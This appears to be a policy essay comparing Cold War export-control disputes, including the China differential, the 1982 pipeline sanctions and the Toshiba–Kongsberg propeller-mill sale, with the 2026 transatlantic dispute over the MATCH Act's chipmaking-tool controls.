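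Japan gave up more than the Europeans did. It had only just regained its sovereignty after the American occupation when it joined COCOM and CHINCOM in September 1952. Washington still worried that Japan would relax its controls to the level CHINCOM required. Under what Gray calls "intense pressure" from Defense Secretary Robert Lovett, the Japanese representative in the United States, Ryuji Takeuchi, promised that Japan would follow American embargoes, including ones Washington had not yet decided on.

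Allied support for the controls weakened after the Korean armistice of July 1953. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told 26 American embassies that the armistice had not made China less aggressive and that they should urge allies to keep their controls, though he expected the allies to grow less willing. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) traced most of the pressure against the differential, the stricter controls on trade with China, to commercial interests in Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. Those four governments, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected on principle, because they thought the same criteria should apply to China as to the European Soviet bloc.

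Beijing encouraged the opposition. It withheld coal and iron ore from Japan and bought rubber at higher prices from countries outside the controls. In Britain it favored a group of traders known as the Icebreakers, whose rivalry with the older China trading houses helped make the embargo a domestic issue.

In March 1956, officials from several American departments estimated in their *Summary Report and Recommendations* (1956) that ending the differential would barely increase any ally's exports except Japan's, which might rise by about 3%. They attributed the allies' pressure to end it mainly to domestic politics. But they acknowledged that China could already get nearly all the items in question from the Soviet bloc or through transshipment, so the differential mostly raised China's costs.

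The same officials worked out what to concede. Britain wanted to abolish the whole differential within a year. In October 1955 Japan had asked for the release of 111 items, and by February 1956 it was asking for about 130, though it would settle for a substantial cut in the controls. The State and Commerce departments were prepared to free 73 items or move them to a list that members would only monitor. They would also relax the controls on natural rubber and let Japan sell China wooden fishing boats. In return they wanted stricter procedures for exceptions and better reporting. The Defense Department wanted to begin with a smaller offer. Britain had once hinted that it might drop the controls on its own, but the officials found it "not clear" that it would take such an "extreme step".

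Meanwhile, the allies were using exceptions more, including a procedure that let them sell many of the extra China items first and notify the committee afterward. Exceptions for China reached $79 million in 1956, equal to almost two-fifths of China's recorded imports from CHINCOM members that year. China's imports of metals and machinery doubled to about $40 million. The differential was losing much of its effect even though the full list was still in force.

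### Britain's exit in 1957

On May 7, 1957, France proposed that CHINCOM phase out the differential within six months to a year. The same day, the United States offered to free many items if the other members would tighten controls on the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support. After two weeks of bargaining, a small group of delegates proposed a compromise, and on May 23 the United States and most other members accepted it. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, and Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

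Britain announced its withdrawal from the differential a week later. Hansard (1957) records a minister telling Parliament on June 4 that the government had ended it and that businessmen should now follow up the new opportunities. Most other members also dropped the differential within months. Britain stayed in COCOM and continued to apply to China the list that members used for the Soviet Union.

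Washington only expressed disappointment; it did not cut Britain's aid or penalize British firms. President Eisenhower had private doubts about the value of the differential, and he was trying to repair relations with London after the Suez crisis of the previous autumn. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more alarmed, and warned in a June 13 memorandum that the allies were treating collective security as a commercial question and might next want to relax controls on the Soviet Union.

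The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971. The CIA thought China could buy virtually any American product from another country, so the embargo mainly denied it a market. The agency estimated that this cost China about $75 million a year in exports it could not sell to Americans and money relatives in the United States could not send home. It estimated that the allies' relaxation of their own controls would save China about $35 million a year in transport costs and premiums paid to smugglers and more expensive suppliers.

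The China differential, rather than COCOM's ordinary embargo, is the closest precedent for the MATCH Act. In both cases the allies already restricted some sales, and Washington wanted them to go further for China. The Joint Chiefs said the differential was meant to slow China's industrial growth and its ability to turn that growth into military power, much as supporters of tool controls now want to slow its chip industry. The Dutch today, like the British in the 1950s, object to treating China as a special case. The MATCH Act also applies to countries such as Russia and Iran, but China is the market the toolmakers would lose.

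The precedent is a weaker guide to whether the controls would hold China back. In the 1950s the Soviet bloc could supply most of what the China differential withheld, whereas only ASML and Nikon sell immersion scanners on any scale. A Dutch decision to keep or abandon a common rule would therefore matter more than Britain's withdrawal did.

### Exceptions as a safety valve

COCOM's members later tried to treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union again. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) describes a new differential, negotiated in 1968 and introduced in 1969, that was meant to hinder Chinese nuclear weapons tests. Members simplified the licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China. The United States wanted to bar all COCOM-controlled computers from China. Japan told the State Department that stricter computer controls were unacceptable. Britain, which was paying about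 half the cost of private research into advanced computers, wanted to sell more of them.

This differential faded without a public break, partly because Washington changed its policy. In April 1969 the State Department advised that easing American restrictions on China to the COCOM level would remove an irritant in relations with allies, especially Japan and Britain. President Nixon lifted the embargo two years later as part of his opening to Beijing. COCOM's members abolished CHINCOM in January 1972, and by March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers, which members could sell as exceptions.

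Exceptions made it easier for governments to accept a list they disliked. A member that wanted to make one sale could request an exception instead of demanding that the others remove the item from the list, and the others could attach conditions on its use. Gong argues that the allies competed for Chinese orders but also had to cooperate, since each needed the others' approval. Governments had good reason not to be too strict with another member's request when they would soon be making their own.

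American companies benefited as well. By 1985, according to Gray, 95% of American applications to COCOM concerned China, which Washington by then regarded as a partner against Moscow. Washington was also sometimes lenient in its own re-export licensing. In 1971 the British company John Brown Engineering needed an American license to sell China gas turbines that contained General Electric components. The Commerce Department promised an answer within two weeks, half the usual time, and John Brown signed a £3.5 million contract that December.

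The harm from this leniency became clear in the case of the Bryant grinding machines. The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont made machines that finished the grooves of miniature ball bearings, which missile guidance systems need. The Kennedy administration had stopped a sale to the Soviet Union after objections from the Pentagon and the Senate. In 1972 the Nixon administration licensed the sale of more than 160 machines, when it wanted better relations with Moscow and officials believed that similar machines were available elsewhere.

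Critics later blamed the grinders for the improved accuracy of Soviet missiles. Other analysts doubted that the machines had made much difference, since Soviet engineers already knew how to build accurate guidance systems. Washington itself, not a reluctant ally, had approved the sale, which made it harder to criticize the Europeans for theirs.

### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

The Reagan administration tried to undo this leniency, which led to its worst trade dispute with the allies. In 1981 Western European companies were signing contracts to help build a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to their countries. American officials feared it would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas. COCOM's members had never agreed to embargo the project, and the European governments supported it.

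After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that built equipment under American licenses. It applied even to contracts they had already signed. The affected companies included John Brown in Britain, which had sold turbines to China with American permission a decade earlier, AEG-Kanis in West Germany, and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. All three were building turbines around General Electric's rotors.

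The Europeans refused to comply. Britain used a 1980 law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, to forbid John Brown and other companies to obey the American order. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The West German and Italian governments also wanted their companies to honor the contracts. When the companies shipped the goods, the Commerce Department blacklisted them, cutting them off from American oil and gas equipment and technology.

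Europeans were angry partly over grain. In 1981 Reagan had lifted President Carter's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, and American farmers were still selling it wheat while Washington told European workers to give up turbine orders. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, otherwise Reagan's closest ally, was among the strongest critics of the sanctions.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982, after less than five months. He said he did so because the allies had agreed to study East-West trade, strengthen COCOM, review export credits and sign no new Soviet gas contracts during the studies. The French government immediately denied being party to any such agreement. Soviet gas began reaching Western Europe through the pipeline about two years later.

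The dispute did lead to further talks on COCOM, and members later tightened some of their controls. But they agreed to those measures in the committee, after Washington had withdrawn the sanctions. Congress had a stronger case for punishing foreign companies in the later case of Toshiba and Kongsberg, because those companies had broken rules that their own governments accepted, while the companies sanctioned in 1982 were obeying their governments.

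### How the Dutch and Japanese came to adopt controls

The United States at first relied on persuasion to bring allies into modern chip controls. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment before the Dutch let ASML's EUV license lapse during Trump's first term. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American toolmakers, then spent months asking the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs.

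Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, announced the result in a letter to parliament in March 2023. Euronews' *Dutch curb on microchip tech exports for China could become EU-wide* (2023) reported that the letter did not mention China or ASML. Schreinemacher said the controls were meant to keep Dutch goods from undesirable uses, avoid long-term dependence on foreign suppliers and preserve the country's technological lead. The government could thus defend the controls at home as a Dutch decision, and officials could still judge each license on its merits.

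In 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over two older ASML scanners, and within a year the Dutch government took over their licensing. The United States made a wider claim in December 2024 but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The limited claim of 2023 seems to have worked. It covered only a few machines, and the Dutch could end it by controlling those machines themselves, without having to refuse every sale.

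Persuasion did not get Washington everything it wanted. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says that early in Trump's second term, officials asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from maintaining their machines in Chinese fabs. Both companies still do. Supporters of the MATCH Act can fairly cite this as evidence that requests alone have reached their limit.

### The campaign against the MATCH Act

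The Dutch government began objecting soon after the bill's introduction. The prime minister, foreign minister and trade minister all raised it when the king and queen visited the United States in the spring, according to the trade minister's written answers to parliament (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*). He wrote that the Netherlands shared its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but that every country was responsible for its own export law. He also objected to a ban aimed at China on legal grounds, because European Union export controls do not single out countries and officials must assess each application on its merits. The British and their allies made a similar argument in the 1950s.

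In June, Sjoerdsma took the case to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reported. Dutch officials could still hope then that the bill would stall. After House leaders attached it to the defense package, the officials focused on getting it removed, and on November 26 Sjoerdsma told parliament that this was now the main priority. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," he said, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

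Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen also visited China on November 25 and said that the Netherlands did not want unilateral decisions with extraterritorial effects. According to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing a divided West, he and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, reaffirmed their governments' consultations on export controls. China can retaliate against ASML, so the Dutch would have reason to keep talking to it even if they were not drifting toward it, as officials in Washington may think they are.

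On November 30, EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Ireland expressed support for the Dutch, along with the five governments already named, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative had come from Congress. Sjoerdsma saw this as an opening, telling reporters that whether the act took effect was "a choice that the administration can make", as quoted in The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*.

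European governments agreed more on the complaint than on how to respond. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the law affected companies like ASML, and that all its instruments were available. He added that France would not react impulsively while Congress was still considering the bill. Michał Baranowski, a Polish deputy minister, urged the EU and the United States to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

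Dutch protests grew sharper in early December. In Paris on December 2, Prime Minister Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and President Emmanuel Macron, speaking beside him, said Europe had to show solidarity when a member state came under economic pressure. The next day, the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*, from Omroep Brabant, the public broadcaster in ASML's home province, reported that the letter warned the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. Senator Scott cleared the bill for the defense package the same day.

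On December 4 Jetten said that the cabinet had sent Congress a letter of its own. A reporter asked whether the government would use ASML's position as leverage, since American chipmakers cannot do without its machines. Jetten did not commit to this or rule it out, answering, "We have to be prepared for everything," according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

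The Netherlands would probably not act alone. In June, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he declined to say which the government might use. One is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws and resembles the act Britain used in the pipeline dispute. Another is the 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows the EU to retaliate against a country that uses economic pressure to change a member's policy.

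ASML could be caught between governments, as John Brown was. A European turbine maker that obeyed Reagan in 1982 risked breaking its own country's law and losing a Soviet contract. If ASML obeyed an American order, it could also face penalties in China. Sjoerdsma described a recent Chinese decree under which Beijing can list and punish foreign organizations that help enforce another country's extraterritorial rules.

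### What Washington offered and threatened

| Episode | What Washington offered | What it threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Act, from 1951 | continued aid | loss of aid | no country lost aid |
| China differential, 1952–1957 | some items freed in return for tighter rules on the rest | very little | Britain withdrew and the others followed |
| Exceptions, 1970s | approval of single sales | its veto in the committee | the list survived and trade grew |
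| Pipeline, 1982 | joint studies of East-West trade | loss of American goods and technology | allies defied the order and Reagan withdrew it |
| Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023–2024 | exemption from American rules | American jurisdiction over some of their tools | both adopted controls, but not on servicing |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | exemption for equivalent controls | mandatory American controls on their firms | undecided |

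Congress wrote both the Battle Act and the MATCH Act to stop allies from selling what American companies could not, but the MATCH Act leaves the president much less discretion. Under the Battle Act, Truman and Eisenhower could excuse an ally whenever punishment would do more harm than good, and they always did. According to Amuse on X, the House text of the MATCH Act that cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee in April expressly bars officials from using its waiver to accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect.

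Congress presumably wants it that way. Allies have little reason to fear a threat that presidents have always waived, and the Dutch and Japanese have seen Washington loosen its own chip controls to get a trade deal. But discretion also let Washington retreat, as when Reagan ended the pipeline sanctions with a radio address. If the MATCH Act became law and the Europeans defied it, a president who wanted to settle would need either an agreement that officials could certify as equivalent or a change in the law from Congress.

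The bill also offers allies less than American negotiators were prepared to offer in 1956, when they were willing to drop controls on dozens of items in exchange for better enforcement. An ally that adopted equivalent controls would get relief only from American controls that the bill itself imposes. It would get no say in what goes on the list and no compensation for its companies' lost sales.

Washington can carry out a threat to cut off American parts more easily now than in 1982. When Reagan imposed the ban, General Electric had already delivered about twenty rotors for the Soviet gas pipeline's turbines, and the French company Alsthom was licensed to make more. ASML needs a steady supply of light sources from San Diego and has no comparable European supplier, so it could not defy an American order for as long as the turbine makers did, even with its government's support. But the Dutch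 can do more harm in return than the British could in 1982, because Intel and other American chipmakers depend on ASML.

### Threat, forum and suppliers

In the 1950s the governments that feared China most tended to support the "China differential", the stricter embargo list for China. According to Gray, American intelligence found in 1956 that South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines backed the differential, while the Europeans increasingly expected tensions to relax. Japan was the exception. It was close to China and had an American military guarantee, but it wanted Chinese raw materials and access to the Chinese market.

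Japan now views China more negatively, and relations have been bad since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organizations, including the defense ministry's research institute (Kurt 2026, *Tokyo urges China to revoke export control ban hitting 20 Japanese entities*). In September it began demanding deposits of up to 99.2% on imports from Japan of a gas used to coat wafers with silicon. Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*, describe this as one of several moves against Japan.

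These measures could make Tokyo more or less willing to tighten controls. They give it more reason to deny China military technology, but they also show what further controls might cost Japan. In the 1950s, Beijing's refusal to sell coal and iron ore seems to have strengthened Japanese demands to relax the embargo. But Japan then saw China mainly as a lost market, whereas today it also sees a military threat. Washington therefore has a better chance of agreement with Tokyo than with the Dutch government, which accepts that chip technology can be dangerous but does not expect to fight China.

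The chipmaking-tool controls have no forum like COCOM, which makes an agreement harder to keep, though perhaps not harder to reach. COCOM did not save the China differential, because the committee needed unanimity. A majority accepted the compromise of May 1957, but Britain could drop the differential on its own. COCOM did give members a common list to fall back on, and it gave Washington a place to hear objections early and let allies make a few sales. If a deal on chipmaking tools broke down today, each government would be left with its own rules. Allies that want an exception also have no committee to ask, only the U.S. government, which will decide whether their licensing is strict enough.

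The EU could fill part of this gap. In March 2023 its trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, raised the possibility of extending the Dutch controls to the whole EU, and the Dutch were interested. A common European position could make an agreement with Washington more durable, but it would require the consent of governments with little at stake in chipmaking. So far European governments have been quicker to oppose American pressure together than to agree on a shared control list.

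The small number of suppliers made the first deal on chipmaking tools easier. CHINCOM had fifteen members, and a concession to one of them brought demands from the rest. For most tools, Washington now needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan, with Germany important for components and South Korea for some equipment. Two sets of talks were enough to produce the 2023 controls.

Having few suppliers also means that nobody can replace a government that refuses. Most CHINCOM members had little trade with China to lose, and American officials could argue in 1956 that the gains from relaxing the differential were too small to matter. That argument will not persuade the Dutch, because the cost falls largely on one company that is central to their economy and that, Eastland reports, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. A small group can agree quickly if every government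 accepts the purpose, as the Dutch and Japanese did for the most advanced machines. The Dutch do not accept it for older scanners that also make car chips, and there is no majority to outvote them.

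## The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair

COCOM's members agreed that the Soviet Union should not have the most advanced machines for cutting ship propellers. Companies in Japan and Norway sold it such machines anyway, and the sale became COCOM's best-known failure. The companies openly shipped the two-story machines to Leningrad and lied mainly about what the machines could do.

### The sale

Toshiba Machine was a Japanese toolmaker just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. In the mid-1970s it turned down a Soviet order for advanced milling machines, which a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently filled. When Soviet buyers came back in 1979 and 1980, the president of Toshiba Machine told the export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". Time reported this account in 1987 from the findings of an American law firm that Toshiba Corporation had hired.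 The parent company wanted to confine the blame to its subsidiary, but the fear of losing orders to rivals is a plausible motive, because Norwegian police later found similar French sales.

The Soviet trade organization Tekmashimport approached Toshiba Machine through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already attracted the attention of export officials, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, took over the negotiations. C. Itoh was Toshiba Machine's usual export agent and apparently did not know that the sale was illegal.

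In April 1981 the Soviets ordered four of Toshiba Machine's largest propeller mills, the MBP-110, for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine also promised spare parts and service for five years. Each machine weighed at least 100 tons and could shape a propeller about 30 feet across.

On a milling machine, an axis is one independent direction in which the cutter or the workpiece can move or turn. Propeller blades both curve and twist, and a machine that coordinates many axes can cut the whole surface accurately in one continuous operation. Accuracy matters on a submarine because bubbles form and collapse around the blades of a badly shaped propeller as it turns, making noise that listening devices can pick up from far away. The MBP-110 could move along nine axes at once, while COCOM's rules allowed members to sell two-axis machines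 to the Soviet bloc.

A nine-axis mill also needs a computer to coordinate its axes, and Soviet negotiators insisted on one from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. They told both companies that the equipment had to be better than the rules allowed. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million on April 24, 1981.

Wicken traces Kongsberg's consent partly to money. The division that made the controllers had hardly ever earned a profit, and the company was threatening to close it. Bernard Green, the British manager who ran its sales to Communist countries, said that Kongsberg would not have won the order if it had obeyed COCOM. The company's salesmen also spent more than 100 days a year in Eastern Europe and knew their customers well. Although Norway had agreed to the embargo, many Norwegian engineers thought that Washington used COCOM's rules to protect American industry,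 and some of the people who had to apply the embargo did not believe in it.

In April 1983, Toshiba Machine agreed to a second sale, of four smaller five-axis mills for $10.7 million. Kongsberg had no part in it. These mills may have mattered more than the larger nine-axis ones. American officials at first believed that the Soviets were using the nine-axis mills to make submarine propellers, but Wrubel reports that by mid-1987 they thought the five-axis mills were used for those and the nine-axis mills for aircraft carrier propellers.

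### Two false specifications

In May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied for an export license from Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which both promoted and licensed exports. The company said it was selling a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, to improve an electric power utility in Leningrad. That model did not appear in its sales brochures. Green told the Norwegian trade ministry that Kongsberg was supplying the NC2000, a controller it had designed for Eastern Europe to stay within COCOM's limits, but Kongsberg actually supplied a version that could control nine axes. Because COCOM permitted two-axis equipment, neither government had any reason to send the sale to the committee in Paris, where other members might have questioned it.

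Neither country's customs service could check a machine's capabilities, but the companies still took precautions. When Soviet engineers visited Japan to inspect their purchase, Toshiba Machine's staff demonstrated its simple functions during working hours and its full capacity after everyone else had left. They also spread the proceeds of one shipment over two accounting periods. Toshiba Machine shipped the large mills in 1983 and early 1984, and Kongsberg employees restored the controllers to their full capacity in Leningrad, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reported. For the second sale, Toshiba Machine called its five-axis mills drilling machines, and MITI again approved the export without question.

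The affair counts against the claim that country-wide controls are easy to apply. Officials did not have to judge the buyer, but they still had to know what the machine was, and they relied on the seller to tell them. COCOM's two-axis limit made this reliance easier to exploit, because a company could describe a forbidden machine using the specification of a permitted one. Congress would avoid that particular weakness in chipmaking controls by covering every DUV immersion scanner, whatever its overlay.

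MITI may have been partly complicit. Wrubel cites a Japanese newspaper report that a MITI official had written Toshiba Machine a memo on ways around COCOM's rules. But the failure can be explained without a conspiracy inside the ministry. Engineers from the two companies traveled to the Soviet Union six times in eighteen months to install the large mills, and nobody in either government seems to have asked why a power utility needed them.

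### Discovery and denial

Popular accounts differ on how the West found out about the sale. In one version, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the machines. In another, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, Kumagai, lost his job and threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba Machine paid him. The company refused, and he wrote to COCOM in December 1985. Wicken accepts the story of the letter, while King's College London says both accounts may be partly true.

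The best record of what followed is *The Toshiba Case* (1990), written for the CIA's internal journal by an officer who worked on the affair. Its chronology begins in early to mid-1986, when the CIA obtained its first intelligence that the Soviets had acquired many important machine tools. The article mentions neither Kumagai nor quieter submarines, though censors cut parts of it before its release. So the letter may well have come first, and the American government knew about the machines long before the newspapers did.

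The United States confronted Japan with the intelligence in 1986, and Japan denied the allegations. MITI had questioned Toshiba Machine early that year, but the executives all told the same false story while employees burned records in the factory's furnaces. In December the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, Fred Iklé, brought the Japanese government fuller intelligence, which it rejected based on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 American officials presented evidence against both companies at a COCOM meeting in Paris, and Japan denied involvement for a third time.

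Norway was doubtful at first too. Its trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found no violation, because the applications contained false information. Defense Minister Johan Jørgen Holst later said that the Americans had made several earlier accusations against Norwegian firms that turned out to be false. One senior Pentagon official also told the CIA that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean, but the agency's evidence changed his mind. Norwegian police began investigating in March and confirmed the American charge within weeks.

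The case became public in March. On March 12 Richard Perle, who ran export control policy at the Pentagon, told Congress that companies from two COCOM countries had done serious damage to American security. The *Washington Times* carried the story on March 20. MITI, the trade ministry, had questioned Toshiba Machine for more than a year and believed its answers. It now questioned the company again and received more false statements, this time stamped with the company president's seal. On April 30 Japanese police raided 14 of the company's offices and homes and took away two roomfuls of evidence, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). They learned the truth from the seized papers in about two weeks, and Japan then admitted the violation.

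The CIA officer's article also records a later accusation that many accounts of the affair leave out. In August 1987 the CIA told the White House and the State Department that it believed, on strong but inconclusive evidence, that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had been transferring significant microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had reviewed the same evidence separately and agreed. Tokyo promised a full investigation and then denied any wrongdoing.

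This mattered because Japan opposed American sanctions on the grounds that the parent company had known nothing. According to the officer, administration officials pressed the CIA to change its assessment, and one told it to publish only what it could prove in court. General Colin Powell left a briefing unconvinced. The accusation remains unproven. By contrast, the milling machine case was unusual because the governments eventually had documents and confessions as well as intelligence.

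### A wider trade

Norwegian police then examined all of Kongsberg's sales to the Soviet Union and published the results in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that over ten years French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls. Much of the equipment ended up in military plants. The police named seven companies, among them Ratier-Forest, Innocenti of Italy and Schiess of West Germany. They asked the other governments for help, but only West Germany cooperated. They also learned that officials in Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

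The trade was less serious than the number of machines suggests. Wicken's study of the police findings counts 141 controllers sold to the Soviet Union since 1974, of which 112 broke COCOM's rules as written. Kongsberg sold 32 of them by 1976, before the members had settled whether the rules covered that type of controller. France had not submitted the milling machines to the committee because it did not accept that the embargo applied to them. Another 55 could control three axes, and Kongsberg had not applied for licences for them, though Western governments commonly granted licences for such equipment when a company asked.

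Wicken identifies 17 controllers that gave the Soviets technology well beyond what COCOM would have accepted. Three went to Volgodonsk in southern Russia from 1978, along with a repair shop that may have let Soviet engineers upgrade simpler models. Ten were for five-axis machines from the French firm Forest-Line, and four were for Toshiba Machine. He concludes that Kongsberg's staff deliberately misled the Norwegian authorities in these cases.

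Small traders usually smuggled Western equipment through third countries, but Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were large, respectable companies that shipped the goods to their declared destination, which made both governments less suspicious. Some Toshiba Machine employees said they believed other countries were breaking the rules too, and visitors to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad reported seeing a French machine cutting a sharply twisted propeller of the kind suited to quiet submarines. A supplier that thinks its rivals are cheating expects to lose the order if it complies, without making the embargo any more effective.

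### How much harm the machines did

American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth. Estimates of what this would cost the United States ranged more widely than any single calculation could explain:

- The Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency and Naval Intelligence put the cost at $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years, in a secret assessment that a Pentagon source described to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. They judged that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development.
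- A member of Congress told Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, that the Navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.
- King's College London gives a range that reaches $100 billion, without naming who proposed the upper figure.

These figures mostly measure what the United States might spend on finding submarines or building its own. They don't isolate how much of the Soviet improvement came from the machines. The Navy could also attribute the full cost of better detection equipment to Toshiba's sale, even if it had wanted that equipment before 1987.

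Many of the people who gave figures for the damage had an interest in how large it appeared. The CIA officer wrote that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's intelligence to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and submarine hunting. Others in the Pentagon were fighting a bill that would have lifted controls on about 40% of restricted goods and reduced the department's say over exports to allies. Perle told Congress that the bill would lead to "dozens of Toshibas". Members of Congress were angry about the trade deficit with Japan. Toshiba and the Japanese and Norwegian governments, however, all had reason to play the damage down.

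The timing counts against the largest claims about the sale's effect on Soviet submarines. According to *Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard handbook on warships, the Soviets had launched new, quieter Akula-class submarines by mid-1984. Kumagai, who had interpreted for Toshiba Machine's technicians, said that the large mills were not ready for use until that autumn. The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the mills had affected the newest submarines. Japanese defense experts dated the reduction in noise to about 1980. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* noted that American officials contradicted one another on whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale.

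Wicken cites an estimate from Norway's defense research establishment that Soviet submarine noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would fall to a twentieth of its starting level in about thirteen years, even without Japanese machines. Soviet engineers had also muffled engines, quieted reactor pumps and improved hulls. Norwegian military experts believed that machinery, not the propeller, was the loudest source of noise on a nuclear submarine. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) also described propellers as only one source, but a significant one.

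Espionage is another explanation for the quieter Soviet submarines. The family of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had sold naval secrets to Moscow for 17 years. Navy Secretary John Lehman gave the ring much of the blame for teaching the Soviets to make submarines quiet, while Defense Secretary Weinberger blamed the milling machines. The two causes may be connected. According to Wrubel, the spies told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its propellers, and Moscow then looked for better tools.

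The most convincing argument that the sale did serious harm is that it helped the Soviet Union make quiet propellers in quantity. Norwegian and American specialists thought that Soviet workers could already finish such propellers by hand, as American shipyards still largely did, though slowly. With automatic mills, the Soviet Union could equip its fleet of some 300 submarines much sooner. Polmar also expected the machines to cause "lots of problems" in the long run by making good propellers faster and cheaper to produce. This was a real military loss, though smaller and later than the one Congress heard about. The 1991 National Academies panel similarly thought the mills might have removed a bottleneck. No one outside the intelligence agencies could measure the loss, because the noise levels of particular submarines were secret.

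### Penalties

Japan imposed administrative penalties first. In May 1987 it barred Toshiba Machine from all trade with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year. King's College London values that trade at more than $100 million. Japan also banned C. Itoh from selling machine tools to the bloc for three months and sent Wako Koeki a warning letter. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, and the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned on July 1.

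The three-year time limit for charging Toshiba Machine with selling the mills had expired before police arrested anyone, so prosecutors charged it instead with supplying parts and software afterward. In early 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined the company two million yen, about $15,700, for its part in business worth $28 million. Two executives received suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. A Foreign Ministry official explained that they were first offenders who had acted for the company and not for personal gain.

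Norway's law was even weaker. Breaking COCOM's rules was not a crime there, so police charged Green with giving the trade ministry false information. A two-year time limit on export offenses ran out on June 4, 1987, early in the case. As Kongsberg's owner, the government could act more directly. It closed the trading subsidiary and its Moscow office, ended all the company's business with Warsaw Pact countries, and barred everyone who had worked on the Eastern sales from future employment at the company. The police later charged two more Kongsberg officials.

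Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and their affiliates for two to five years. The ban could have cost Toshiba billions of dollars a year in sales. The Reagan administration opposed it, arguing that mandatory punishment would discourage allies from cooperating and invite them to retaliate against American companies.

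American companies also fought the ban, because many depended on Toshiba. Apple, for example, bought the printer for its desktop publishing system from Toshiba and had no other supplier. An electronics industry official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* that Congress was coming to see that the harm to American business would far exceed the benefit.

Congress passed a milder version in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988. For three years the act banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, which Norway had already closed. The parent companies could still sell to American consumers but not to the federal government, also for three years. Japanese officials had objected that punishing such exports was their job, not Congress's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.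 The Dutch now make the same objection to the MATCH Act, but they reject the rule itself, whereas Japan in 1987 had accepted the rule and was defending its right to enforce it.

### Stricter enforcement in Japan and Norway

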